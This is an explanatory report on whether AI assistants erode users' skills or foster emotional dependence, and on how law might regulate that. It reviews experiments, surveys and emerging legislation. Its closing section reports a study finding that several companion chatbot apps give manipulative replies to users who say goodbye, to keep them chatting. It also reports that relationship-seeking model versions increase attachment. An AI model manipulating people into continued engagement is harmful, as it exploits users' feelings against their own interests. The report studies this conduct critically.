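# Regulating AI products for their effects on users' long-term capabilities

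## What does it mean to regulate a product for its effect on users' abilities?

Chatbots, coding assistants and other artificial intelligence (AI) products now do mental work that people used to do themselves. Regulating such a product for its effect on users' abilities means making its developer legally answerable for how months or years of use affect what a person can do. The person may lose skills, never learn skills they would otherwise have learned, or become dependent on the product.

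A 15-year-old in Pennsylvania got mostly B's in algebra during the school year and then failed the final. He had come to rely on an AI search tool on his school-issued laptop for the answers to his daily schoolwork. He told The Wall Street Journal that "it was hard to think" in a test without the tool. O'Neill (2026) retold his story in the New York Post article *70% of teens admit to using AI for schoolwork*, which also reported a survey by Common Sense Media, a group that studies children's use of technology. In that survey, 70% of teenagers aged 13 to 17 used AI for schoolwork, and 63% said they did so simply to get answers. Pew Research Center (2026) found that one in ten US teenagers did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help.

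The second case involves a professional software engineer. In *Stack Underflow*, Malouf (2026) describes working at a large technology company and passing most questions to an AI agent, even those colleagues asked in meetings. After more than ten years of coding, Malouf took a coding test. The problem was simple, and Malouf could have taught someone else the solution, but could not write the code and gave up.

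Both stories are anecdotes, and pupils failed algebra long before chatbots existed. They still illustrate a useful distinction, because the boy may never have learned what he was missing, while Malouf had once known it well.

### The basic terms

Both of them engaged in cognitive offloading. Risko and Gilbert (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading*, defined this as using physical action to reduce the mental demands of a task. Their examples were tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture and setting a phone reminder for an appointment. In the debate about AI, the term usually just means handing a mental task to a tool instead of doing it oneself.

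Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, describe it as gradual and partial, which fits Malouf, who still knew how software should be put together but lost fluency in writing it. The pupil seems instead never to have learned the skill, because the AI did the work that would have taught it. Writers on medical training call this never-skilling. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, adds mis-skilling, where a clinician absorbs the AI's errors into their own later reasoning.

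The main measure of these effects is unaided performance, or how well a person does a task without the AI. Deskilling is easier to detect than a failure to learn a skill in the first place. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, points out that a deskilled person once did well on an assessment and now does worse. A pupil who never learned algebra has no earlier score to compare with, so a regulator could detect the loss only by finding pupils who learned without the tool and comparing the two groups.

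Dependence is reliance that a person cannot give up without marked loss of function or distress. Emotional dependence is dependence on a chatbot for comfort, company or approval, often at the expense of other relationships. Companion chatbots, which their makers build or market to sustain a personal relationship with the user (legal definitions differ), are the obvious setting for it. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, cites research in which people unintentionally formed such relationships with systems they had been using to get work done. Some researchers go further and speak of addiction, though Chalkidis and Søgaard note that neither of the two standard diagnostic manuals recognises an addiction to AI.

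Most reliance on tools is useful and needs no regulation. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, observe that people have always handed memory and calculation to outside aids, and have often reorganised their mental work as a result without any general decline. They worry about delegation without structure, where the machine also takes over judging and evaluating. AI is usually compared with the pocket calculator. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, grant that slower mental arithmetic is a small loss, since calculators are reliable, the skill is narrow and mistakes typically do little harm. They think large language models, the systems behind chatbots, differ in two ways. The models are not yet reliably correct across the areas where people use them, and the abilities at stake, such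 as critical reasoning and judgement, are ones that much else depends on. The first difference shrinks as models improve, and Greengrass already cites experiments in which a model outperformed physicians at diagnosis. A case for regulation should therefore rest on the second difference, which better models do not reduce.

The word "overreliance" causes confusion because researchers and companies use it in two senses. Ibrahim and colleagues use it for relying on a model beyond its real capabilities, especially by accepting a wrong answer. They distinguish it from overdependence, a lasting pattern of letting the machine replace one's own judgement and learning. Large companies also mostly use "overreliance" to mean accepting wrong answers. Among the corporate documents collected in *Unmitigated?* (2026), one gives the example of a doctor who accepts an incorrect output, and another contains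 a warning that uncritical trust amplifies errors. Chalkidis and Søgaard, however, use "over-reliance" for delegating too much at the expense of one's own capabilities, which can happen even when the answers are right.

Overreliance, in the narrow sense of accepting wrong answers, can fall while deskilling gets worse. If an assistant never made mistakes, its users would have no wrong answers to accept, but they would also have even less reason to practise. Evidence from a company that its users are catching more of the AI's mistakes is worthwhile, but it doesn't show that they could do the task alone.

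### The chain from design to harm

To hold a developer responsible, a regulator has to connect a design choice to harm to a user. That means showing that a design feature led to a pattern of use, that this pattern reduced practice, that less practice lowered unaided performance, and that lower performance caused harm. For the Pennsylvania pupil, the feature would be that the tool supplies finished answers at once. He takes them every day, so he practices less algebra, performs worse in the exam room, and fails.

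Evidence that a product's design changes how people use it does not show that this use changes their abilities. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment in which people requested help from a simulated assistant more often when requests cost less. After the researchers removed the assistant, people who had requested help did worse than those who had not. The first result links a design choice to a pattern of use, but some of the gap in the second may come from who chooses to ask for help.

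*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) presents deskilling as depending more on how people interact with an assistant than on whether they have one. If that is right, it helps the case for regulation, because developers design the interaction. It also makes blame harder to assign, because users shape the interaction too, and so do other people. A school issued the laptop, a teacher set the homework, and in Malouf's industry the whole workplace has moved to AI agents. Any of these schools, teachers or employers could prevent the deskilling without the developer's help. The US education news outlet The 74 reports in *The end of homework?* (2026) that teachers across the country are already rethinking or abandoning homework because pupils hand it to AI.

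A sceptic will question the last link, between lower unaided performance and harm. If the assistant is always available, the loss may never hurt anyone, just as few people suffer because they cannot shoe a horse. One answer is that the assistant is sometimes unavailable, as in an exam, an outage or a job interview. A better answer is that people who supervise AI need the skills to take over when it fails. *Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards*, a review of the dangers AI brings to workplaces, warns that workers whose skills have weakened may be unprepared to do so. Similarly, the defence and data company Palantir says in a document quoted in *Unmitigated?* that people who monitor self-driving vehicles cannot reasonably be ready for an emergency after long inactivity, and can make it worse. This answer is strong for clinicians and for engineers who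 maintain important software. It is much weaker for hobbyists who write small programs, and a law that treated the two groups alike would be hard to defend.

### Why ordinary product safety misses it

Product safety law developed around products that fail. When a battery catches fire and burns someone, an investigator can trace the burn to a fault. When an AI assistant gradually weakens a user's skill, an investigator has very little evidence to start from.

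An AI product can weaken its users' skills even when it works as asked, so that the homework comes out right and the code runs. In *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), Kevin Crowston, an information scientist at Syracuse University, says that people can perform at a high level because "they're basically borrowing skills from the AI" without developing those skills themselves. Greengrass draws on research into learning to explain why: the conditions that make learning laborious can also make it last. People buy the product to save effort, but that saving may be what does the damage, and the manufacturer cannot repair it like a faulty battery.

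The harm also happens at no single moment, because each act of delegation may be reasonable, even efficient, while many together erode the skill, as *AI as Teammate* describes. Accident records will tend to miss this. Ibrahim and colleagues searched 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database for cases in which people had relied on AI without checking it properly, but the database collects reported harms, and a pupil who copies a correct answer every evening for a year is unlikely to appear in it.

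*Why we turn to AI systems*, a paper by the European think tank CFG, raises the same difficulty about mental health. A rule that applies only after a clinical diagnosis takes effect months or years too late, and because conditions such as depression have many causes, a company can always blame another one. CFG proposes that the regulator establish whether a specific feature acts through an identified causal pathway to harm, without having to show that the product alone caused a person's condition. This is easier to prove, but only once the pathway has been established, and researchers are still working on that for the loss of skills.

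A user's loss of ability does not show while they still have the product. Lenharo reports a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated, non-AI system for more than a decade. When they lost access to it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a similar pattern with AI, in which people are often more capable with the system but may be less capable than before without it. It adds that the field evidence for this loss is still slight. One reason is that sales figures, user ratings and the quality of finished work all come from people who still have the product. Greengrass therefore wants periodic checks of how clinicians reason with the AI switched off.

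### The legal tools

Lawmakers have several tools for harms of this general kind. One hypothetical product is enough to show how they differ: a homework assistant that gives a complete answer as soon as a pupil pastes in the question.

A feature ban would forbid an AI product from giving instant complete answers, perhaps only to users below a certain age. An inspector can check compliance in minutes. But the ban would also affect a pupil who has already tried the problem and wants to compare solutions, and a developer can often build something that has the same effect but falls outside the ban's wording.

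A design duty is a legal duty about how a product is built and behaves by default, rather than about single pieces of content. It might require an assistant to start with a hint when helping a pupil, and to let the pupil or a parent change that setting. The EU's 2026 proposals on addictive design are an example. Addictive design covers features that prolong or intensify use by weakening a user's control over it.

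A duty of care requires a developer to take reasonable or proportionate steps against foreseeable harm to others, but lets the developer choose those steps. What the duty covers depends largely on which harms count as foreseeable. The more researchers publish about lost skills, the harder it becomes for a developer to argue that it could not have foreseen them.

A duty of risk assessment requires a company to work out what harm its product may do and, usually, how it will reduce that harm. The EU's Digital Services Act, its main law on online platforms, imposes this duty on very large services for a list of serious dangers it calls systemic risks. These services must also pay for a yearly independent audit of whether they met their duties under the law. In February 2026 the European Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok for addictive design, which CFG counts as the first administrative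 use of the systemic-risk duties in relation to mental health. An assessment of the homework assistant would be of little use unless somebody had tested pupils without it.

Liability applies after someone has been harmed. That person sues, and a court decides whether the developer must pay. In March 2026 a US jury found Meta and YouTube negligent over addictive platform design. CFG describes the verdict as the first of its kind, and it is under appeal. The pupil who failed his algebra final would have to show that the assistant caused the failure, rather than the teaching or his own choices.

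### What the new laws leave out

Most of the new law on dependence concerns emotional dependence in minors, and lawmakers have done little about the loss of skills. Chalkidis and Søgaard found no AI law or proposal outside China that directly addressed deskilling. The Chinese measures they cite deal with human-like chatbots and users' mental health, using tools such as time quotas and reminders. AI researchers have neglected the subject too. When Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the titles and abstracts of some 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025, they found ten on threats to users' cognition or mental health and none on deskilling. A keyword search will miss papers that use other words, but hardly enough to change this conclusion.

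Severity explains more of the imbalance than prevalence does. Politicians learned of emotional dependence through reports of suicide and psychosis, which involved specific victims and dates, and CFG argues that such extreme cases have set the terms of the debate. A slow decline in algebra or Java skills has no specific victim or date. Figures on prevalence do not obviously explain the imbalance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an OpenAI estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week show signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment, while Pew Research Center found that 54% of US teenagers had used chatbots for help with schoolwork. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first counts possible harm and the second counts only use, but schoolwork is clearly a common use of chatbots.

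CFG also objects to drawing the line at childhood, since the vulnerabilities that justify protecting children do not disappear at eighteen. The present line excludes both cases. The Pennsylvania pupil is of an age that lawmakers want to protect, but he failed an exam, which is not the kind of harm they have had in mind. Malouf is an adult who uses the assistant for paid work, so neither the age nor the kind of harm fits.

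## Does using AI leave people less able to work without it?

The Pennsylvania pupil and Malouf both did badly without AI, but neither could know how they would have done on the test if they had never used it. Several teams of researchers have studied this by giving AI to a random half of a group, taking it away and then testing everybody. Many of these experiments last an hour or less. They show that people do worse straight after the AI is taken away, but they are far too short to show whether people stay worse.

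### Ten minutes with an assistant

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people in the United States, recruited online. In the first, 354 people worked on 15 fraction problems, the easiest of them like 5/6 − 1/3. About half, chosen at random, had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first twelve problems. The researchers had already given the assistant each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. Participants could skip any problem without penalty, and the researchers counted skipping as giving up.

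The AI group solved 57% of the last three problems, compared with 74% for the control group, which never had the assistant. The AI group also skipped 20% of them, compared with 11%. These gaps are large for a session of about 13 minutes, and they are probably overestimates. The researchers had dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, to exclude people who could not do fractions at all, but participants with the assistant could pass that check by copying its answers. The exclusions left 185 of 191 people in the AI group but only 120 of 163 in the control group. The control group had therefore probably lost more of its weakest members, which would have produced a gap even if the assistant had no effect.

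To address this problem, Liu and colleagues repeated the fractions experiment with 667 people and tested everyone's ability before anyone had AI. They also gave the control group a sidebar showing solutions the participants had already seen, then took it away as they did the AI, in case the sudden change of screen had affected performance. People now dropped out of the two groups at nearly the same rate. The gap in correct answers shrank to six percentage points, with 71% for the AI group and 77% for the control group. The gap in skipped problems, 10% against 7%, was small enough that it could be due to chance.

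A reading experiment with 201 people used questions from practice material for the SAT, the US college entrance test. The AI group answered five questions with an assistant and then three without it. On the last three, the AI group got 76% right and the control group 89%. The AI group also skipped more questions, 8% against 1%, although in this experiment the researchers counted any answer within five seconds as a skip, since nobody could have read the passage that fast.

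Researchers often express such gaps as a fraction of the standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary between people. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026), a synthesis of research on AI and learning, gives about 0.42 for this whole series, but that is the figure from the reading experiment. The repeat of the fractions experiment found a gap of 0.20. This result deserves the most weight because the experiment was the largest of the three and fixed the known flaw.

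How people used the assistant seems to matter a good deal. In the larger fractions experiment, 61% of the AI group reported using it mainly to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as the control group. All of these groups had scored similarly on the initial ability check. But the AI users chose how to use the assistant, so Liu and colleagues do not claim that asking for hints protected anyone.

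Overreliance in the narrow sense, accepting wrong answers, can explain little or none of the effect, because the assistant had the right answer to every problem. The participants, all adults, are also unlikely to have forgotten how to subtract fractions in ten minutes. A simpler explanation is that the control group had just practised eleven or twelve problems, seeing the correct solution after every mistake, and much of the AI group had not. Liu and colleagues suggest another, that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so unaided work starts to feel like a burden. If so, the size of the effect may depend on the stakes, since participants were paid the same however they answered, and someone sitting an exam has more reason to keep trying.

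*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* includes a logic-puzzle experiment in which participants also chose how to use the assistant. Those who had asked it for help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for the other participants.

### Learning a new tool on the job

Most adults once knew fractions, but Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied people learning something new. They asked 52 programmers, more than half with at least seven years' experience, to complete two tasks with Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for running several operations at once. None had used Trio before. Half had a chat assistant, built on GPT-4o, that could write the full solution. Everyone had at most 35 minutes for the tasks, then took a quiz without AI.

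The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, about a quarter lower than the other group's 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company that employs Tamkin and supported the study through its fellowship programme. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, or finding out why code fails. The AI group also did not finish significantly faster on average, partly because some participants spent up to 11 minutes composing questions to the assistant.

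Screen recordings suggest a plausible reason for the gap. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors and had to fix them alone, while the typical programmer with AI ran into one. Fixing some of those errors required understanding how Trio works. This fits the finding Greengrass uses from research on learning, that laborious practice can have lasting benefits.

Shen and Tamkin sorted the AI users into six patterns of use. In the three patterns where people asked about concepts, or asked for explanations along with code, average scores ranged from 65% to 86%. In the three where people left the writing or debugging to the assistant, averages ranged from 24% to 39%. People who repeatedly asked the assistant to find and fix their errors scored worst and were also the slowest. These differences are large enough to justify another experiment, but they are a poor basis for a rule because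 each pattern contains only two to seven people, and the one with the highest average contains two.

Participants took the quiz right after the tasks, in a session that lasted about an hour. They received a flat $150 and had no job that required them to remember Trio. Shen and Tamkin expect newer coding agents, which work with much less human involvement, to reduce learning further, because a chat assistant at least forces the user to think of a question. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that coding agents raise productivity but harm understanding.

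In an early pilot of Shen and Tamkin's study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin had to change recruitment platform and watch screen recordings to get a usable control group. Researchers who cannot monitor their participants risk comparing AI users with other AI users, which would understate the difference between working with and without AI.

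This experiment shows a failure to acquire a skill among people who were otherwise experts. It does not measure deskilling, because no participant already knew Trio.

### Studying with a chatbot

Trials with students have had mixed results. Fan describes the largest, in which Bastani and colleagues gave about a thousand high-school pupils mathematics practice with or without a chatbot based on GPT-4. Pupils with the chatbot did 48% better than the others on the practice problems, but 17% worse on a later exam without it. The researchers detected no harm from a version that gave hints. The worse exam results are roughly what happened to the boy in Pennsylvania, but the researchers could attribute them to the chatbot because they had assigned it at random.

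In another trial in Fan's synthesis, with 117 participants, ChatGPT improved the essays people wrote with it but made no detectable difference to what they knew afterwards or how well they applied that knowledge elsewhere. They did check their own work less while using it. A trial this small could have missed a modest effect on learning in either direction.

Contractor and Reyes gave some of 211 participants access to an ordinary AI assistant, then tested everyone under supervision without AI. Those given access scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on average, and most of the advantage remained a week later. The gains were concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts. People who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had access. This trial is the best evidence against any simple claim that AI makes people less capable. A law that assumed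 harm from access alone would have been wrong about the average participant.

In the trial with the longest delay before testing, Barcaui gave 120 participants a surprise test 45 days after they had studied. Those who had unrestricted use of a chatbot while studying scored eleven percentage points lower than those who had studied by traditional means. So a shortfall in learning can last for weeks. But the trial covered only one period of study, so we can't tell from it whether a student who works this way for three years keeps falling further behind.

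The averages alone could give a much more favorable impression. One meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, estimates the benefit of ChatGPT at 0.7 standard deviations. Fan warns that this figure measures performance, and that reviews reporting outcomes separately find a short-term boost and uncertain transfer to other tasks. Study quality is also a problem, since only 21% of the 56 studies in one review had enough participants to meet minimum standards of statistical power.

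Data from learning platforms cover far more people. Rismanchian and colleagues analysed 3.2 million interactions on a platform that adapts exercises to the student. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time on the kinds of problem that AI could solve. Their scores then fell on supervised tests of retention and rose on unsupervised ones. Copying from a chatbot would produce both changes, while a general decline in effort or a change in who used the platform would not easily do so. However, the study is observational, so other explanations remain possible.

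*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) finds that newer cohorts of competitive programmers practise in a style consistent with AI use, but says this does not establish that AI caused the change.

### Doctors and other professionals

Most of the evidence so far concerns learning. To study deskilling, researchers have to find people who were good at something before AI arrived. The best-known example comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen. This image-recognition software has little in common with a chatbot, except that it takes over part of the user's work.

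In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues examined how doctors' performance in colonoscopies performed without AI changed after four Polish centres introduced it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of these examinations in the three months before AI was introduced and 22.4% in the three months after. The rate fell by six percentage points (margin of error 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth, and the fall persisted after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

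The study measured a skill that matters to patients, which makes its result more worrying than a quiz result, but its design is much weaker. It did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so other changes between the two periods, such as in the mix of patients, could have contributed. The data run from September 2021 to March 2022, according to Reiss in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*, so the comparison is roughly of autumn with winter. Only 19 doctors performed the 1,443 examinations, so the average would move if a few of them did unusually badly in one period.

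*Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence on whether clinicians keep their skills after working with AI. Not everyone in the field expects the Polish result to hold up. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls that study's findings on the same type of software a "reassuring signal".

Researchers have begun to cite a second study of doctors in stronger terms than the original used. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) argue that developers train their models too much for immediate satisfaction. They support this with a year-long study of cancer specialists in which, they write, early productivity gains came with a gradual erosion of expertise. In that study, *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) followed the first twelve months of an AI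 system for planning radiation treatment at a North American hospital group with five sites. Their 42 participants were radiation oncologists, physicists, administrators and dosimetrists, the specialists who work out how to aim the dose. The researchers held 24 interviews, five workshops and 52 sessions in which they watched staff think aloud as they worked.

The system was a success by the hospital's own measures, and planning became 15% faster. But the researchers also saw habits change. One dosimetrist who used to draw up three or four plans by hand now often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's version. A senior oncologist told them, "My intuition is rusting." By the ninth month, at least three of the seven dosimetrists admitted they had become slower at planning by hand.

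All of this is testimony, apart from one informal exercise. During a workshop, the researchers asked "a couple of" dosimetrists to make a plan without AI. They managed it, but took longer than they used to. The paper gives no times for either, and there was no comparison group. It also attributes a remark from the exercise, about having "unlearned" some optimisations, to a participant it elsewhere lists as a physicist rather than a dosimetrist. Partway through the year, the researchers added a feature to the software to discourage staff from accepting its plans too readily, so the later months do not quite reflect ordinary use.

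Experienced people's reports about their own work deserve weight, and it is unlikely that all of these specialists are imagining a decline in their skills. But the study shows only that they believe their skills declined, and Ehsan and colleagues leave measuring the decline to future research. The clearest case of loss after very long use is still the accountants in Lenharo's article, who forgot routine tasks after more than a decade of automation, but their software was not AI.

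### Surveys and brain recordings

Much of the public alarm comes from surveys. In the best known, Michael Gerlich found that people who used AI more also handed over more of their thinking and did worse on measures of critical thinking. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) point out in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* that these are associations from a cross-sectional study. Such a study looks at each person at a single time, so it cannot show which came first. People who find reasoning hard may turn to AI for that reason, and people with less time or schooling may both use AI more and score lower.

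Liu and colleagues' larger fractions experiment shows how badly comparing users with non-users can mislead. Among the people given the assistant, 37 reported not using it. They solved 89% of the final problems, while those who used it for answers solved 65%. A survey of this group would have shown that 24-point difference, whereas comparing the randomly assigned groups showed a difference of six points. Some of the discrepancy arises because the six-point average includes people who used the assistant lightly or not at all. But the non-users also beat the control group by twelve points, though neither group had used AI. With only 37 people, some of that gap may be luck, and the rest presumably reflects the kind of person who chooses not to use an available assistant.

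Surveying the same people repeatedly is of limited help if the questions are about their impressions. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (Ru, 2026) discusses a survey in which Zhu and colleagues went back to the same respondents three times. The survey recorded how respondents thought their abilities had changed, and Zhu and colleagues claim only to have found associations.

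The results of two November 2026 surveys of software developers depended heavily on the question asked, and neither survey tested anyone's skill. In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 64.2% of respondents named skill degradation as a challenge. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), developers compared their work with AI to their work without it. They reported fixing bugs and solving hard problems independently practically as much as before. But they also reported much less stepping through code with a debugger, less reading of documentation, less deep concentration, and losing track more often of what their code was meant to do. They seem to be fixing bugs in a different way, and debugging was where Shen and Tamkin found their widest gap.

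A small study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) attracted attention because it appeared to show the effect inside the brain. Kosmyna and colleagues had 54 adults write essays in three 20-minute sessions over four months and recorded their brains' electrical activity by electroencephalography (EEG). Participants who wrote with a language model were worse at quoting from their essays immediately afterwards than those who used a search engine or no tool. They also showed weaker connectivity, meaning less coordinated activity between brain regions.

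Liu and colleagues count this study among those with small samples. Jolakoski and colleagues object to how people have interpreted it, because the recordings show how engaged the brain was during the task and do not establish permanent damage. To show a lasting effect, the researchers would have to test people after they had gone back to working alone. The study did include a further session in which participants swapped conditions, but only 18 volunteers took part. The study ran for four months, but each participant's three main sessions added up to an hour of writing.

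### How long the loss lasts, and how far it spreads

A regulator can rely on one finding: on some tasks, people who have just had an AI that supplies complete answers do worse without it than people who never had it. These tasks include arithmetic, reading questions, school mathematics and learning a code library. Contractor and Reyes's result shows that this does not happen with every task or every way of using AI. Most of the loss probably comes from missed practice, so the finding is a stronger argument about pupils and trainees than about people like Malouf.

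The evidence that established professionals lose skills is only suggestive. The doctors' detection rates, the dosimetrists' accounts and the older case of the accountants all support that conclusion, and their agreement carries some weight because they come from quite different methods. But none has a control group that would rule out other causes. A hospital would still be unwise to ignore a possible six-point fall in detection while it waits for a better study.

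Claims that AI is making people less intelligent in general go well beyond this evidence. Cash and colleagues, cited by Ru, accept that repeatedly handing an activity over to AI may weaken the skill involved, depending on how people use the AI, but they warn against inferring a broad decline in basic ability. Jolakoski and colleagues' mathematical model allows for an irreversible decline in human reasoning, but they call that a hypothesis and an open question.

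Nobody knows how common the loss is either. Anthropic classified 574,740 conversations between students and its assistant, and in about 47% of them the student gave an instruction and took the result with minimal engagement. This resembles the behaviour associated with poor scores in the experiments, but no one has checked whether it is the same, and the records contain no test results. Fan concludes that the existing research does not support claims about whole populations in either direction.

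The largest gap in this research is that none of these studies followed people as they returned to regular unaided work to see whether their skills recovered. One of Ehsan and colleagues' participants makes at least one treatment plan a week without the AI to stay in practice, but nobody has tested whether that is enough. The harm is more serious if skills recover slowly or not at all. If a doctor's ability to spot adenomas returns after a fortnight without the software, a hospital can schedule time for that. If it takes years to return, or never does, patients will receive worse care whenever the software fails.

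## Do people become emotionally dependent on chatbots?

Some people clearly become emotionally dependent on chatbots. They describe grief when a company withdraws their chatbot, and some say they have nobody else to talk to. We know much less about how common this is, or how often the chatbot is the cause. Trials lasting a few weeks have found small average rises in some signs of attachment. Studies that followed people for a year cannot separate the effect of the chatbot from that of the loneliness that drew people to it.

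### How researchers measure dependence

Researchers mostly measure emotional dependence by asking people how they feel. The questionnaire in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) includes the statement "I am deeply emotionally dependent on interacting with the AI" and another about feeling sad and anxious for fear of losing the connection. Other questionnaires measure problematic use, which *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) defines as a pattern of use that a person finds hard to regulate and that interferes with other parts of life. The two need not occur together, since someone may badly miss a chatbot and still sleep well and get to work.

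Usage logs don't depend on people judging themselves accurately, but they record how long someone talked, not whether they could stop. Transcripts reveal more. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) coded people's chats with AI companions and found 25 instances of emotional dependence occurring together with what it calls relational harm. One participant felt sad about "venting to an AI because it feels like I have no one else". Counts like this cover one group of participants, so they cannot show how common dependence is among users in general.

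Distress when access ends is more direct evidence of dependence. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, with GPT-5. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) quotes a user "in full grief mode" and others mourning it as a friend. The backlash led OpenAI to restore GPT-4o to paying users for a time, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026). The grief seems real, but people who post about a loss are not a random sample of users and may be a tiny share of them.

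### The OpenAI and MIT trial

The best-known experiment is a 28-day trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, which Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. The 981 participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice. They also assigned each person to discuss personal topics (such as what they were most grateful for), non-personal topics (such as how history shaped technology) or anything they liked, which made nine conditions in total. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

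Dependence was low at the first measurement, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers took that measurement after a week of use, so it included any attachment that formed in the first few days.

The assigned conditions made little difference. After the researchers adjusted for time spent with the chatbot, people with either voice scored slightly lower on loneliness, dependence and problematic use than people with text. The largest gap was in dependence, where people with the engaging voice scored about a tenth of a point lower than people with text. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but slightly less dependent than people who chose their own.

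People with the engaging voice used the chatbot for 6.2 minutes a day on average, and people with text used it for 4.4. If longer use increases dependence, a comparison of voice and text that adjusts for time understates any harm the voice does.

The time people chose to spend talking to the chatbot was more consistently linked to bad outcomes. Those who talked more each day finished the month lonelier and more dependent, with more problematic use and less contact with other people, even after allowing for their scores at the start. But the study did not assign anyone to talk longer, so people whose month was going badly may have talked more for that reason. Fang and colleagues describe the link as a correlation. Use was also not very heavy, averaging 5.3 minutes a day across participants and under 28 minutes for the heaviest user.

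Participants as a whole became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less over the month. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the time of year could explain both changes.

A second paper on the same trial, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), found a clearer effect of the assigned topic. Participants said whom they would choose to talk to about a personal issue, and could pick both AI and a person. Among those who had discussed personal topics, the share who would choose AI rose from 32% to 43%, and the share who would choose a person fell from 83% to 72%. Neither share changed much among those who had discussed non-personal topics. So people can come to prefer a chatbot for personal matters without reporting that they need it, which the dependence questionnaire would miss. However, these are stated preferences, and nobody checked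 whom the participants actually turned to afterwards.

### Friendlier models and longer studies

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tested a design feature more directly in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). They adjusted the internal workings of an open model to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to acting very eager for a relationship. They then randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

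The versions that sought a relationship left people sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points on a 100-point scale. They also became less appealing over time. People at first rated them 11 points more engaging than the cold versions, but by the twentieth session the lead had shrunk to 4 points. Attachment was strongest at a moderate level of friendliness, and the typical model released in 2025 was fairly close to that level.

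Kirk and colleagues also found that 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern that researchers associate with dependence. That figure includes people who had the cold versions. The relationship-seeking versions raised the share showing this pattern by about four percentage points, and by about nine among people who also discussed emotional topics. The study measured "wanting" by the trend over a month in how sad people felt when a conversation ended, which is a much weaker sign of dependence than being unable to stop.

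Evidence covering a year comes from surveys without random assignment. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries. Increased use of chatbots for company predicted greater loneliness later, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation, but did not predict a decline on a broader measure of social connection. People who felt less connected later used chatbots more. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution.

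Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were still heavily engaged spent less time with people in person and reported lower well-being. The researchers measured engagement, contact and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so any of them could have affected the others.

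Suh and colleagues followed up with 114 people a year after an experiment in which five weeks of social and emotional chatbot use had increased attachment but not self-reported dependence. Stronger motives for using AI, even practical ones, predicted more problematic use a year later. Using AI to manage feelings explained more of this link than how often people used it. The researchers measured problematic use only at the follow-up, so they could not tell whether it had increased.

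### Messages that delay a goodbye

Companion apps often try to keep a user chatting after the user says goodbye. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had a language model play the user on six popular apps, chatting for four exchanges and then saying goodbye, 200 times per app. By the researchers' coding, an average of 37% of the replies to these goodbyes were manipulative in five of the apps: 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies, so a company can evidently build a companion that doesn't manipulate users who say goodbye.

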